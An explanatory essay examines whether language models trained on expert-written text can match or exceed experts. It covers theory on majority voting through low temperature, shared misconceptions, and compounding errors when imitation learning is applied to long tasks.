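# Can language models become experts by training on what experts write? Theory and evidence on expert data and online error

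## The claim about expert text and the objection to it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. Its information about subjects such as medicine and law comes mostly from an enormous body of writing rather than from programmers. Experts wrote some of that writing, including doctors answering patients, engineers correcting each other's code, and lawyers arguing cases. Some people expect a model trained on enough expert writing to become as competent as the experts. Others reply that experts wrote only a small part of what is online, that much of the rest is wrong, and that a program trained to continue text will reproduce the errors too.

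### How developers make a language model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of about 50,000. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token would have got a higher probability. The loss, or penalty, at each position is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand. It does not depend on whether the text is true. If a web page repeats the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, the model lowers its loss by predicting the myth.

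OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, and text that other models wrote. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl and gives the same size range.

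A freshly pretrained model only continues documents. Given a question, it may add three more, as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A little fine-tuning on text that looks like conversation turns the model into an assistant, which keeps what the model learned in pretraining. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early days, recalled his surprise at this in *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This kind of fine-tuning is imitation learning, in which the model learns to do what a demonstrator did but gets no information about how well the demonstration turned out.

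Reinforcement learning supplies that information. In Karpathy's example, a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, and three reach the textbook's answer. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely. Karpathy finds this crude because a successful attempt can include wrong steps, which training also rewards. Still, it is a different source of skill from copying, and he pointed out that it can lead a model to solutions a person might never come up with. Developers use both methods. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. So when a released model does an expert's job well, its skill may come from the expert text or from reinforcement learning.

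### What "as competent as an expert" can mean

An expert interaction is a record of an expert dealing with a person or a task, such as a consultation, a forum answer, a correction or a worked case. A textbook chapter does not count, even if an expert wrote it, because it sets out conclusions without responding to anyone's particular problem.

Developers pay for such records because they can have plenty of text in a field and still lack any example of the skill they want, as the research group Forethought explains in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). For example, a developer may own thousands of finished financial models but nothing that shows how anyone built one. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, the company also mentions working with "experienced professionals"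 on data that represent real knowledge work.

A model could converge on the experts in three ways. Suppose a hundred cardiologists read the same set of difficult cases. A model could sound like them, with the right vocabulary and caution, and still get the diagnoses wrong. It could be right about as often as the average cardiologist, or it could match the best of the hundred. If expert competence means doing the expert's task as well as the expert, as judged by results, then sounding like an expert doesn't qualify. It is probably the easiest of the three to learn from text, though, and a lay reader can easily mistake it for competence.

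Matching the average expert and matching the best one need different explanations. A model that faithfully copies all hundred cardiologists is right about as often as a typical one of them, unless something removes their individual mistakes. A low temperature, a setting that keeps a model to its most probable answers, can sometimes do this. Training on expert text also does not obviously take a model past the best expert. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things that experts built. To go beyond it, someone has to construct better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, and counts reinforcement learning as a method that already does it.

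### The claim, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the claim runs like this:

1. What experts write, above all in expert interactions, shows their competence.
2. Given enough of it, a model can learn to predict what experts would write, in new cases as well as old ones.
3. Predicting experts that well requires their competence, or produces it.

If all of this holds, enough expert text makes a model as competent as the experts.

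Experts' writing may not show their competence. A nurse can see at a glance that a patient is getting worse and write down only the temperature. The premise about prediction has a less obvious problem, which is that the loss counts every token equally. A consultation letter may run to 300 tokens, of which the diagnosis takes up three. A model can predict the letter very well on average because the greeting, grammar and standard phrases are easy, and still do badly on the three tokens that the doctor needed ten years of training to write.

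Most of the argument has been over whether a model that predicts text well thereby becomes competent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) defended the idea that it does in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, contrary to the common assumption that a model trained on human text cannot become smarter than the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picked 101 and 103, multiplied them, and typed 10403, 101, 103. To predict what comes after 10403, a reader has to factor it. Yudkowsky granted that a GPT model would not manage this for large primes, but he maintained that the prediction task can require more ability than the writer had. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example, because the scientists wrote down what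 happened in their experiment, while a predictor has to work it out beforehand.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes. A model needs a good deal of information about a particular person to predict which mistake that person will make. If it then writes as that person, it makes the same mistake without being as error-prone as the person, just as an actress can make a character's mistakes without sharing the character's tendency to make them.

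*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published in the newsletter *AGI Friday* in 2026, restated the argument with an example credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the example, doctors write case histories of a disease they do not understand. One patient farmed bats, came in with a cough, and later ran a fever. A model that keeps getting better at predicting the fever from the earlier lines ends up with a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

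The doctors in this story are not competent at what the model learns to do. The knowledge comes from the course of the disease, which they recorded faithfully. So the example supports a slightly different claim from the original, that a model can learn more from text that records outcomes than the writers knew. If the doctors had written down only their guesses, the model would have learned to predict guesses.

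Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay also pointed out that one can infer little about what a particular system will achieve from what its training objective rewards. Even the essay's defenders claimed only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This means the objective does not cap models at human level, but it gives no reason to think that a particular model, trained on particular text, will get close to that level. One commenter added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped relying solely on predicting human text.

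*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) directly measured how far prediction and competence can differ. In a guessing game on ordinary web text, 60 people read part of a passage and repeatedly named the most likely next token, seeing the right one after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses they averaged 29 percent. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 56 percent, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each stayed between 26 and 32 percent. The gap is partly an artefact of people not being used to thinking in tokens, and counting only whole words narrowed it considerably. In a second game, which asked for probabilities, people did worse than GPT-2, though that result depends on how well people can state odds.

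Yet those same people write more coherently than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign probability to all the plausible ones and can score better by predicting details that have little to do with whether the text makes sense. The result supports Yudkowsky's position because it shows that human ability doesn't limit how well a model can predict. But predicting text better than people doesn't by itself make a model more competent than they are.

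In March 2023 Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could ever do more than match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could just ask a smart enough model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that to predict people well, a model has to learn what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts and feelings, and that it can then combine characteristics into a person who never existed. He thought this would work to "a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

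Whether a model trained on expert text becomes an expert depends on what it extrapolates. A novelist can write a brilliant detective without being able to solve real crimes, because the novelist decides in advance who did it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise account of a related difficulty. It treats a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what would follow if those words had appeared in its data. A user can therefore condition on the observation that a text appeared, but not on the text being true. A prompt that introduces an eminent physician's answer establishes only that some page contains that introduction, and the page could be a medical journal, an advertisement or a novel. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a web address attached to the text could be fake or mislabelled. By November 2025, Sutskever himself told Patel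 that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

Scott Alexander offers another kind of support in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), where he compares language models to brains. According to the neuroscience theory of predictive coding, the brain learns a model of the world by constantly predicting its next sensory signal. The analogy makes it plausible that prediction alone can lead to understanding. But language models predict text that people chose to write, rather than sensory signals.

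### The objection, premise by premise

The objection starts from those people:

1. Experts wrote only a small share of the text online.
2. Much of the rest is wrong, or comes from people who do not know.
3. A model trained to predict text reproduces what is common in it.

Hence the model will pass on the errors, and more text of the same kind will not help.

Karpathy's description of pretraining data supports the objection. He told Patel that a random document from a leading laboratory's data is "total garbage", such as stock tickers and slop from all over the internet. He said that text like a *Wall Street Journal* article is extremely rare and that the average example contains factual mistakes and nonsense. But he also holds that the models work despite this, because at scale "the noise washes away" and some of the signal remains, although he said he did not know how. This is an insider's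 impression rather than a count. He also complains more about waste than about falsehood, since developers have to build very large models to hold all the junk, and most of the capacity is used for memory.

"Noise" may be the wrong word for some of the errors in online text. If a hundred people misremember a date, they tend to misremember it differently, so the right date can still be the most common one. These are independent errors. A popular misconception is a shared error, because many writers make the same mistake, and adding more text repeats it. It is reasonable to expect a large amount of text to compensate for independent errors, but not for shared ones.

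"Garbage" covers several kinds of text, but the objection depends on two: false text, which asserts something untrue, and uninformed text, whose writers are guessing. Guesses are sometimes right, and wrong ones may differ from one another, so uninformed text does the most damage when everyone guesses the same way. Irrelevant text, such as a page of stock tickers for someone who wants medical advice, uses computing power but does little other harm, because it puts no wrong answer next to a medical question. Outdated text can do more harm. OpenAI gives the period of its web crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, long enough for some advice to have been right when it was written and wrong now. A model can learn which answer belongs to which year if the pages are dated, but undated old advice works much like false advice.

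The premise that models reproduce what is common also needs qualifying, because a model predicts what is common *given the text so far*. After the opening of a clinical guideline, it predicts what usually comes next in clinical guidelines, however many bad health forums there are. The share of nonsense on the whole internet therefore matters less than the share in text that resembles the prompt, and it matters even less if the model can tell good sources from bad ones.

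The two arguments are compatible. Like Yudkowsky's actress, who knows better but makes the mistake anyway, a model could learn what experts know to predict experts, learn the popular misconception to predict everyone else, and give the misconception to a user whose question reads like a forum post. The model would then have the expert's knowledge, and the remaining problem would be getting it to use that knowledge in its answers.

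### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Experts' text shows their competence | Studies comparing what experts do with what they write down or can explain |
| Enough text lets a model predict experts, even in new cases | Theory and experiments on copying an expert through a long task, where one slip can lead to situations the expert never met |
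| Good prediction brings competence | Experiments with simulated experts and novices of known skill, in which researchers score the model's own results |
| Experts wrote little of the text online, and much of the rest is wrong | Surveys that sample text and check it against an independent standard |
| A model reproduces what is common | Training runs on known mixtures of true and false text, and runs that filter or rewrite the text first |

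Released models are relevant to the conclusions of both arguments, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Their developers combined pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's success does not show that copying was enough. A model tested straight after pretraining is clearer evidence, where a developer has published one. Fine-tuning on experts' own demonstrations is closer still to the original claim, because the developers know who wrote the examples.

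## Theory: what a model that copies many writers will answer

When writers disagree, a model trained on all of them learns how common each answer is. Suppose a hundred people write down the year their local hospital opened. Thirty-five give the right year, and the other 65 split evenly among 13 wrong years. A model that copies them perfectly gives the right year a probability of 35 percent and each of those wrong years 5 percent.

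Pretraining favours exactly those numbers. They give the model an average loss of about 3.3 bits on the hundred answers. A model that gave the right year a probability of 79 percent and split the rest evenly would be far more useful to anyone asking about the hospital. But its loss would be about 4.0 bits, because it would put too little probability on what 65 people wrote.

### Why a perfect copy cannot beat its best source

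Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a general result. They call all the writers experts, however little they know, and write fᵢ(y | x) for the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. If each of the k experts is equally likely to answer every question, a perfect copy gives each answer the average of their probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

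Each answer earns a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R is the average reward over a set of test questions. The reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards, so the copy's score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average is never larger than its largest member:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is their Proposition 1. They call it transcendence when a model scores higher than its best source, and the proposition rules this out for a perfect copy. Asking a perfect copy a question is like asking one of the hundred people, picked at random.

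### Lowering the temperature takes a vote

The software that draws answers from a model can change the proportions. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the software squares every probability. The right year was seven times as likely as any one wrong year and is now 49 times as likely, which makes the model right about 79 percent of the time. At 0.25 it is right more than 99 percent of the time, and as the temperature nears zero the most common answer takes everything. (Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which gives other values in between but has the same limit.)

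So the model answers every question correctly, even though only about a third of the writers get each one right. If a different 35 people are right on each question, everybody scores around 35 percent on a long exam, while the model scores 100 percent. The right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong answer, so it doesn't need a majority, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote.

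Mathematicians have studied such votes since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large jury choosing between two verdicts is almost certainly right if each member is independently right more than half the time. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the many results that followed. With two options, the "more than half" condition is strict because all mistaken votes go to the same answer, so 65 mistaken people would outvote 35 correct ones even if they made their mistakes independently.

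Zhang and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that a model achieves transcendence at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the vote, which always gives the most common answer, scores higher than the best expert. They then prove that the vote does so in two cases.

Proposition 3 concerns a single noisy expert, who sometimes picks at random instead of giving the right answer. Even if a doctor answers at random nine times out of ten, on questions with ten options, the right option still gets 19 percent of the doctor's answers, while each of the others gets 9 percent. A model trained on these answers would therefore pick the right option when sampled at a low temperature.

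In Proposition 4, many specialists are each perfect in one field and guess at random in all the others. If the test covers at least two fields, a model that copies them all will beat every one of them at a low enough temperature. But the right answer may be only slightly more likely than each wrong one. With a hundred specialists and 14 possible answers, one person knows the answer and 99 guess, so the right answer gets about 8.1 percent and each wrong one about 7.1. The model would need a temperature of about 0.05 to be right even half the time. If just two of the 99 shared a misconception instead of guessing, their wrong answer would become more likely than the right one.

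### When the most common answer is wrong

The same hundred people also answer a question about what to do for a nosebleed. Again 35 are right (sit up, lean forward and pinch the nose). But 50 say to tilt the head back, a popular misconception, and the remaining 15 split evenly among three other wrong answers. At temperature 1 the model is right 35 percent of the time, as it was on the hospital question. At 0.5 this falls to about 32 percent, at 0.25 to 19 percent, and near zero the model always says to tilt the head back.

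*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found the same dividing line some years earlier in neural networks that sort things into classes. The researchers gave many training examples wrong labels and skewed the errors towards particular classes, up to the point where the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. The networks performed well as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one.

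Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out this condition. A forum post, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, retells how Francis Galton studied a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The post concludes that a language model's ceiling is the wisdom of the crowd rather than that of any one member. One reader objected that this works only to the extent that people are limited by noise rather than bias, and that bias might be the main limit. Galton also took the median guess, whereas sampling a model at a low temperature picks the most common answer, which for the weight of an ox may only be a round number.

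A language model picks one token at a time rather than voting on whole answers, and the temperature acts on each pick. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that this amounts to sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) says that temperature compares next tokens "without information about the answers they lead to". Suppose 40 people recommend aspirin for a headache and write only that word, while 60 begin with "It depends" and continue in six different ways, ten people to each. In a vote on whole answers, aspirin wins by 40 to 10. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "It depends", by 60 to 40, and ends with advice that only ten people gave.

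Karan and Du wrote a procedure that approximates the vote on whole answers and ran it on three small models. Without further training, it nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes exceeded them on a coding test. So these models already assigned fairly high probability to good answers, but ordinary sampling often missed them.

### Telling the writers apart

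Ten of the hundred people are doctors. Nine of the doctors gave the right advice about nosebleeds, and one said to tilt the head back. If each passage in the training text has a source label showing what kind of writer produced it, a model can learn what doctors write separately from what everybody writes. When asked for a doctor's answer, the model then draws on those ten people alone.

| How often the model is right | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
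|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: 65 wrong, split over 13 answers | 35% | 79% | 100% |
| Nosebleed: 65 wrong, 50 of them agreeing | 35% | 32% | 0% |
| Nosebleed, asking for a doctor's answer | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The labels don't have to be very reliable. Suppose some of the other 90 people also call themselves doctors but are right no more often than the rest of the 90. The right answer keeps its lead until these impostors outnumber the real doctors by about three to one. This partly eases the concern raised by Hubinger and colleagues that labels can be fake, but a field with a lot of confident quackery could easily exceed that ratio.

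Even where nobody labels the text, the question does some of the sorting, because different people answer different questions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, build this into the mixture. They replace the equal weights 1/k with g(i | x), the probability that expert i is the one who answers question x:

f̄(y | x) = Σᵢ g(i | x) fᵢ(y | x)

Suppose a doctor answers 90 percent of medical questions and 40 percent of legal ones correctly, while a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions and 40 percent of medical ones correctly. Each scores 65 percent on an exam split equally between the two subjects. If both write equally often about each subject, a model that perfectly copies their mix of answers also scores 65 percent. If each writes 80 percent of the answers in their own field, the model scores 80 percent, higher than either of them, when sampled at temperature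 1 and without any vote. If each writes 80 percent of the answers in the other's field, the model scores 50 percent.

Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts, a and b. A perfect copy can beat both only if

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_x is an expert's expected reward on question x and E is the average over the test questions. In words, each expert must tend to answer more often where they are better than the other. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. It also shows how much Proposition 1 depends on equal weights, which Zhang and colleagues had acknowledged when they noted that unequal ones might make transcendence possible. Abreu and colleagues give a practical reason for caring about this route, which is that non-experts often share misconceptions, so nobody can count on a majority vote.

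### Cunningham's model

Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had already reached a similar view by a different argument. He described five ways an imitator can do better than the people it imitates. It can average out their noise, and it can answer each question like the specialists who usually write about it. It can combine observations made by different people. It can also start from better assumptions than people do, or take judgements that people make but can't explain and apply them to new tasks.

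In his formal model, every question is a list of yes-or-no features and every feature has a hidden weight. The answer is the sum of the weights for the yes features minus the sum for the no features. People see the answers to a few questions, estimate the weights, and write some answers down. A computer then estimates the weights from what they wrote.

Suppose the answer is a patient's risk relative to the average, and three features have weights of 5, 2 and 1. Each feature adds its weight if present and subtracts it if absent. Anna has seen a patient with all three features, whose risk was 8, and one who lacked only the second, whose risk was 4. Ben has also seen a patient with all three, and one who lacked only the third, whose risk was 6. A new patient has only the first feature, so the true risk is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Anna can work out that the second feature has a weight of 2, but she can't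 tell how to divide the remaining 6 between the other two. She splits it evenly and answers −2. Ben can work out only the third weight, so he splits the remaining 7 evenly and answers −1. A computer with both sets of notes can solve for all three weights and answers 2.

Neither of them would have said 2, and a vote could not have produced it, because a vote can only choose among answers that somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. They define transcendence as beating the best single person over a whole test. Cunningham's strictest standard requires beating whoever does best on each question, and he thought that reducing noise and combining specialists would not be enough to meet it.

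Cunningham's result holds only if Anna and Ben write down only what they saw. If Anna never records her second patient, the computer has no more information than Ben does. If both of them write down answers for every possible patient, including guesses, Cunningham conjectured that the computer would learn the average of their weights. It would then put Anna's second patient at 2.5, halfway between the 4 she observed and Ben's guess of 1.

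The two theories therefore treat guessing differently. In Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4, people can guess freely outside their fields, because random guesses are spread over many answers and a model sampled at a low temperature rarely repeats them. Cunningham's computer averages numbers, so every guess pulls its answer away from the truth. He concluded that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. In the nosebleed example, even a small tendency of this kind changes the result. If each doctor wrote three answers and everyone else wrote one, correct answers would outnumber advice to tilt the head back by 53 to 52.

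Cunningham expected a model to do worse than the average person on subjects where the people who write most know least, such as conspiracy theories and partisan politics. He also noted that a model answers questions about astrology as an astrologer would. The wording of a question can matter too. He suggested that "Where will Venus be on June the 16th?" would get what people believe, while "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" might get a better prediction than any person could make, if the model had found a pattern in the records that astronomers had missed. He knew of no clear case of this. By February 2026, in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, he thought that models trained on human judgement get to the limits of human expertise "but rarely beyond", and that training against real-world results took them further.

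### What the assumptions hide

Zhang and colleagues assume that their learner has unlimited data, can fit any pattern perfectly, and is tested only on questions that could have come up in training. Real models have none of these advantages.

With unlimited data, a model would see many answers to every question, but in real text many facts appear only once, so there is no most common answer to learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from patterns. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one that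 never appeared, and a model can only guess at those. It could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but then it would no longer match its training text. Much the same may be true of advice on a rare disease if only one specialist ever wrote it down.

A model that fits its training text badly makes mistakes that none of the writers made. Kalai and colleagues' simplest example is a program that predicts each word from only the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", which could be followed by either "her mind" or "his mind". If he and she are equally common, the program will be wrong at least half the time, however good its training text is.

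Modern models fit far better than that. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. For pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence, confidence matched accuracy well on four sets of questions. It matched less well after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or when the model reasoned step by step.

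This supports the theory indirectly, since a model's confidence can be accurate on average without the model matching the writers on each question. It also suggests how much voting can improve accuracy. If the share of answers that agree exactly matches the share of questions answered correctly, then on questions where 70 percent of a model's answers agree, always giving the most common answer is right 70 percent of the time, while drawing answers at random is right at most 58 percent of the time. The most common answer is wrong on the other 30 percent of these questions, where lowering the temperature only makes the model more consistently wrong.

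Zhang and colleagues point out that after about 15 moves, almost every chess game reaches positions that no other players have faced. A model then has to treat similar positions as if they were the same, and the proofs don't show when that works. This problem is worse in long tasks, because a model's early mistakes can lead it to questions that none of the writers it learned from had to answer.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a survey that found 65 percent of online answers wrong would not be enough to predict how a model trained on them will answer. The model could always be right about the hospital and always wrong about the nosebleed. Predicting which questions it will get wrong requires knowing how often the mistaken writers agree with each other, and whether anything in the text or the prompt distinguishes them from the writers who know the answer.

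## Theory: copying an expert through a long task

Unlike answering a single question about a nosebleed, treating a patient for a week takes dozens of decisions, and each one changes the situation in which the doctor makes the next. Suppose a model learns from the records of a doctor who always tests a patient's kidneys before prescribing a certain drug. One day the model skips the test and prescribes the full dose to a patient whose kidneys are failing. By the third day the drug has poisoned the patient, and the doctor's records don't show how to treat this because the doctor's testing always prevented it.

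### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it copies. Let ε be the share of steps the learner gets wrong in situations from the expert's own records, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step is worth at most one point, the learner loses at most T²ε points more than the expert. On an exam of T unrelated questions, the limit would be Tε.

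The square appears because the learner has T chances to slip, and in the worst case each slip makes every later step wrong. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, someone sitting the exam would get 0.1 answers wrong on average, while a learner that never recovers from a slip would get 4.9 steps wrong. With 200 steps, these averages rise to 0.2 and 18.8.

In many real tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. For example, a driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back. But a learner has to learn how to steer back, and a good driver's records contain few examples of this because good drivers rarely drift.

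Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's records. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert gives the right step for every situation the learner reached. The researchers add these answers to the original records, train a new learner on everything, and repeat. The expert's answers therefore cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game, where the expert was a person, and at Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

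With DAgger, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by roughly uTε, where ε measures mistakes in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. If even the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying. So DAgger would help with the poisoned patient only if a good doctor could still treat the poisoning.

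### Copying without a penalty for length

For more than a decade, researchers generally took these results to mean that plain copying suits long tasks badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can work just as well for them. They analysed copying with the same loss that pretraining uses, added up over each whole record. Suppose a task earns one point if it succeeds and none if it fails, and the expert always takes the same step in the same situation. The learner chooses among M possible ways of behaving, one of which is the expert's. After n complete records, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most

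8 ln(2M/δ) / n

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the task. With a million candidates and 10,000 records, the shortfall is at most 1.5 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand.

The proof relies on the learner and the expert facing identical situations until they first differ. The chance that they ever differ is therefore the same whether one follows the expert or the learner through the task. Minimising the loss over whole records keeps this chance small, and a difference can lower the learner's score by at most the one point that the task is worth. This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because they took an error rate per step as given and asked how much it could lower the score, while Foster and colleagues asked how many records a learner needs.

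The result depends on two main conditions. The expert must be clean, meaning that the learner is judged against whoever made the records. The model must also be able to represent the expert, meaning that some setting of its parameters behaves exactly as the expert does. The proof also needs a fixed limit on the total reward and a model that uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert's choices vary, halving the shortfall can take four times as many records instead of twice as many.

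Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, querying the expert live can't in general improve on copying. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results on generating text were similar but less clear.

### When the expert makes mistakes

If the person who made the records sometimes slips, the theorem promises only a copy that is about as good as that person, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, asked what it takes to match the expert that this person would be without the slips. They describe the noisy expert as a mixture:

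π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) π*(a | s) + η ν(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the clean expert takes step a in situation s, η is the error rate, and ν gives the probability of each step when an error occurs.

On a single question, a low temperature makes an error rate of 5 percent harmless. But on a task of 100 steps, only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the records, or about 0.6 percent, are free of error. To learn what the clean expert does at step 100, a learner needs records with no earlier mistakes, because in the others the expert may be dealing with the consequences of one.

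Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of stored records needed to match the clean expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task, in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^(T+2). No method that uses only stored records can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if the clean expert always takes the same step in the same situation. The table applies their formula to a 5 percent error rate, leaving out constant factors.

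| Steps in the task | Records free of error | Stored records needed, compared with a clean expert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.9 times as many |
| 50 | 7.7% | 14 times as many |
| 100 | 0.6% | 190 times as many |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 32,000 times as many |

The learner can instead attempt the task itself and ask the noisy expert for advice in every situation it reaches. Bad advice at step 40 doesn't ruin the attempt, because the learner takes the steps and the expert only comments on them. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, assigns a weight to each candidate way of behaving and raises the weights of those that best predict the advice. The number of attempts it needs grows at most with T²/(1 − η)². Going from 100 steps to 200 quadruples this bound, whereas a learner with only stored records could need about 170 times as many records.

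Most of these theorems assume that the learner knows the error process, meaning both η and ν, which Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. This assumption strengthens the result against stored records, since a learner that doesn't know the error process has a harder task, but it weakens the case for live advice.

One theorem about live advice drops the assumption, but it requires that the clean expert always take the same step in the same situation and that the errors be spread out. If α is the highest possible error rate and ρ is the largest share of errors that can fall on any one step, the condition is α(1 + ρ) < 1, which makes the right step more common than any single wrong one. The hospital question from the previous section meets this condition, with a value of about 0.70, but the nosebleed question does not, with a value of 1.15. So live correction can remove independent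 errors but not a misconception that the doctors share, because they would teach it to the model again.

### Tests with a teacher model

Developers already use live correction, with another model in place of the expert. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own attempt, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that attempt. Sriraman and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's stored records.

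In the first test, a small model had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing down the running total at each step. The noisy teacher replaced the total with a random digit 20 percent of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. Roughly 9,000 of its 3 million records, or about 0.29 percent, had no errors.

A student trained on those records failed to learn the task, and so did one trained with standard on-policy distillation. That method samples the student's attempts at temperature 1, so the student sometimes produced a stray digit and left the correct path. Once it had, the teacher's advice was random. In the version based on NAIL, the student always took its most probable step and reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher was flawless, training on stored records also worked, and the student learned faster from them than from any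 kind of live advice.

The experiments used a deliberately harsh kind of noise. In some runs with milder noise, a few errors in the stored records helped, perhaps because they exposed the student to situations it would otherwise not have seen.

The other test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, which solved 9 percent of the problems before training. Its teacher, with 1 billion parameters, solved 60 percent at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. Training on stored records from the temperature-4 teacher made the student worse, while NAIL raised its score above 9 percent. However, the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether both versions of NAIL did so.

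A high sampling temperature can keep a teacher model from solving any problems, but the teacher can still help because the temperature doesn't change which next token is most probable. Human experts don't supply next-token probabilities. At best they say what they would do next, so the result may not apply to them.

Live advice also outperformed plain copying on GSM8K with the temperature-1 teacher. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the student may be too small to represent its teacher, in which case the guarantee for plain copying doesn't apply.

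### When the model cannot do what the expert does

In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They made experts by training models further with reinforcement learning and used the original models as students, so each student could represent its expert. Students fine-tuned on their expert's stored answers matched the expert on number puzzles and mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor speed. But when a much stronger outside model supplied the GSM8K solutions, the fine-tuned student fell well short of that model.

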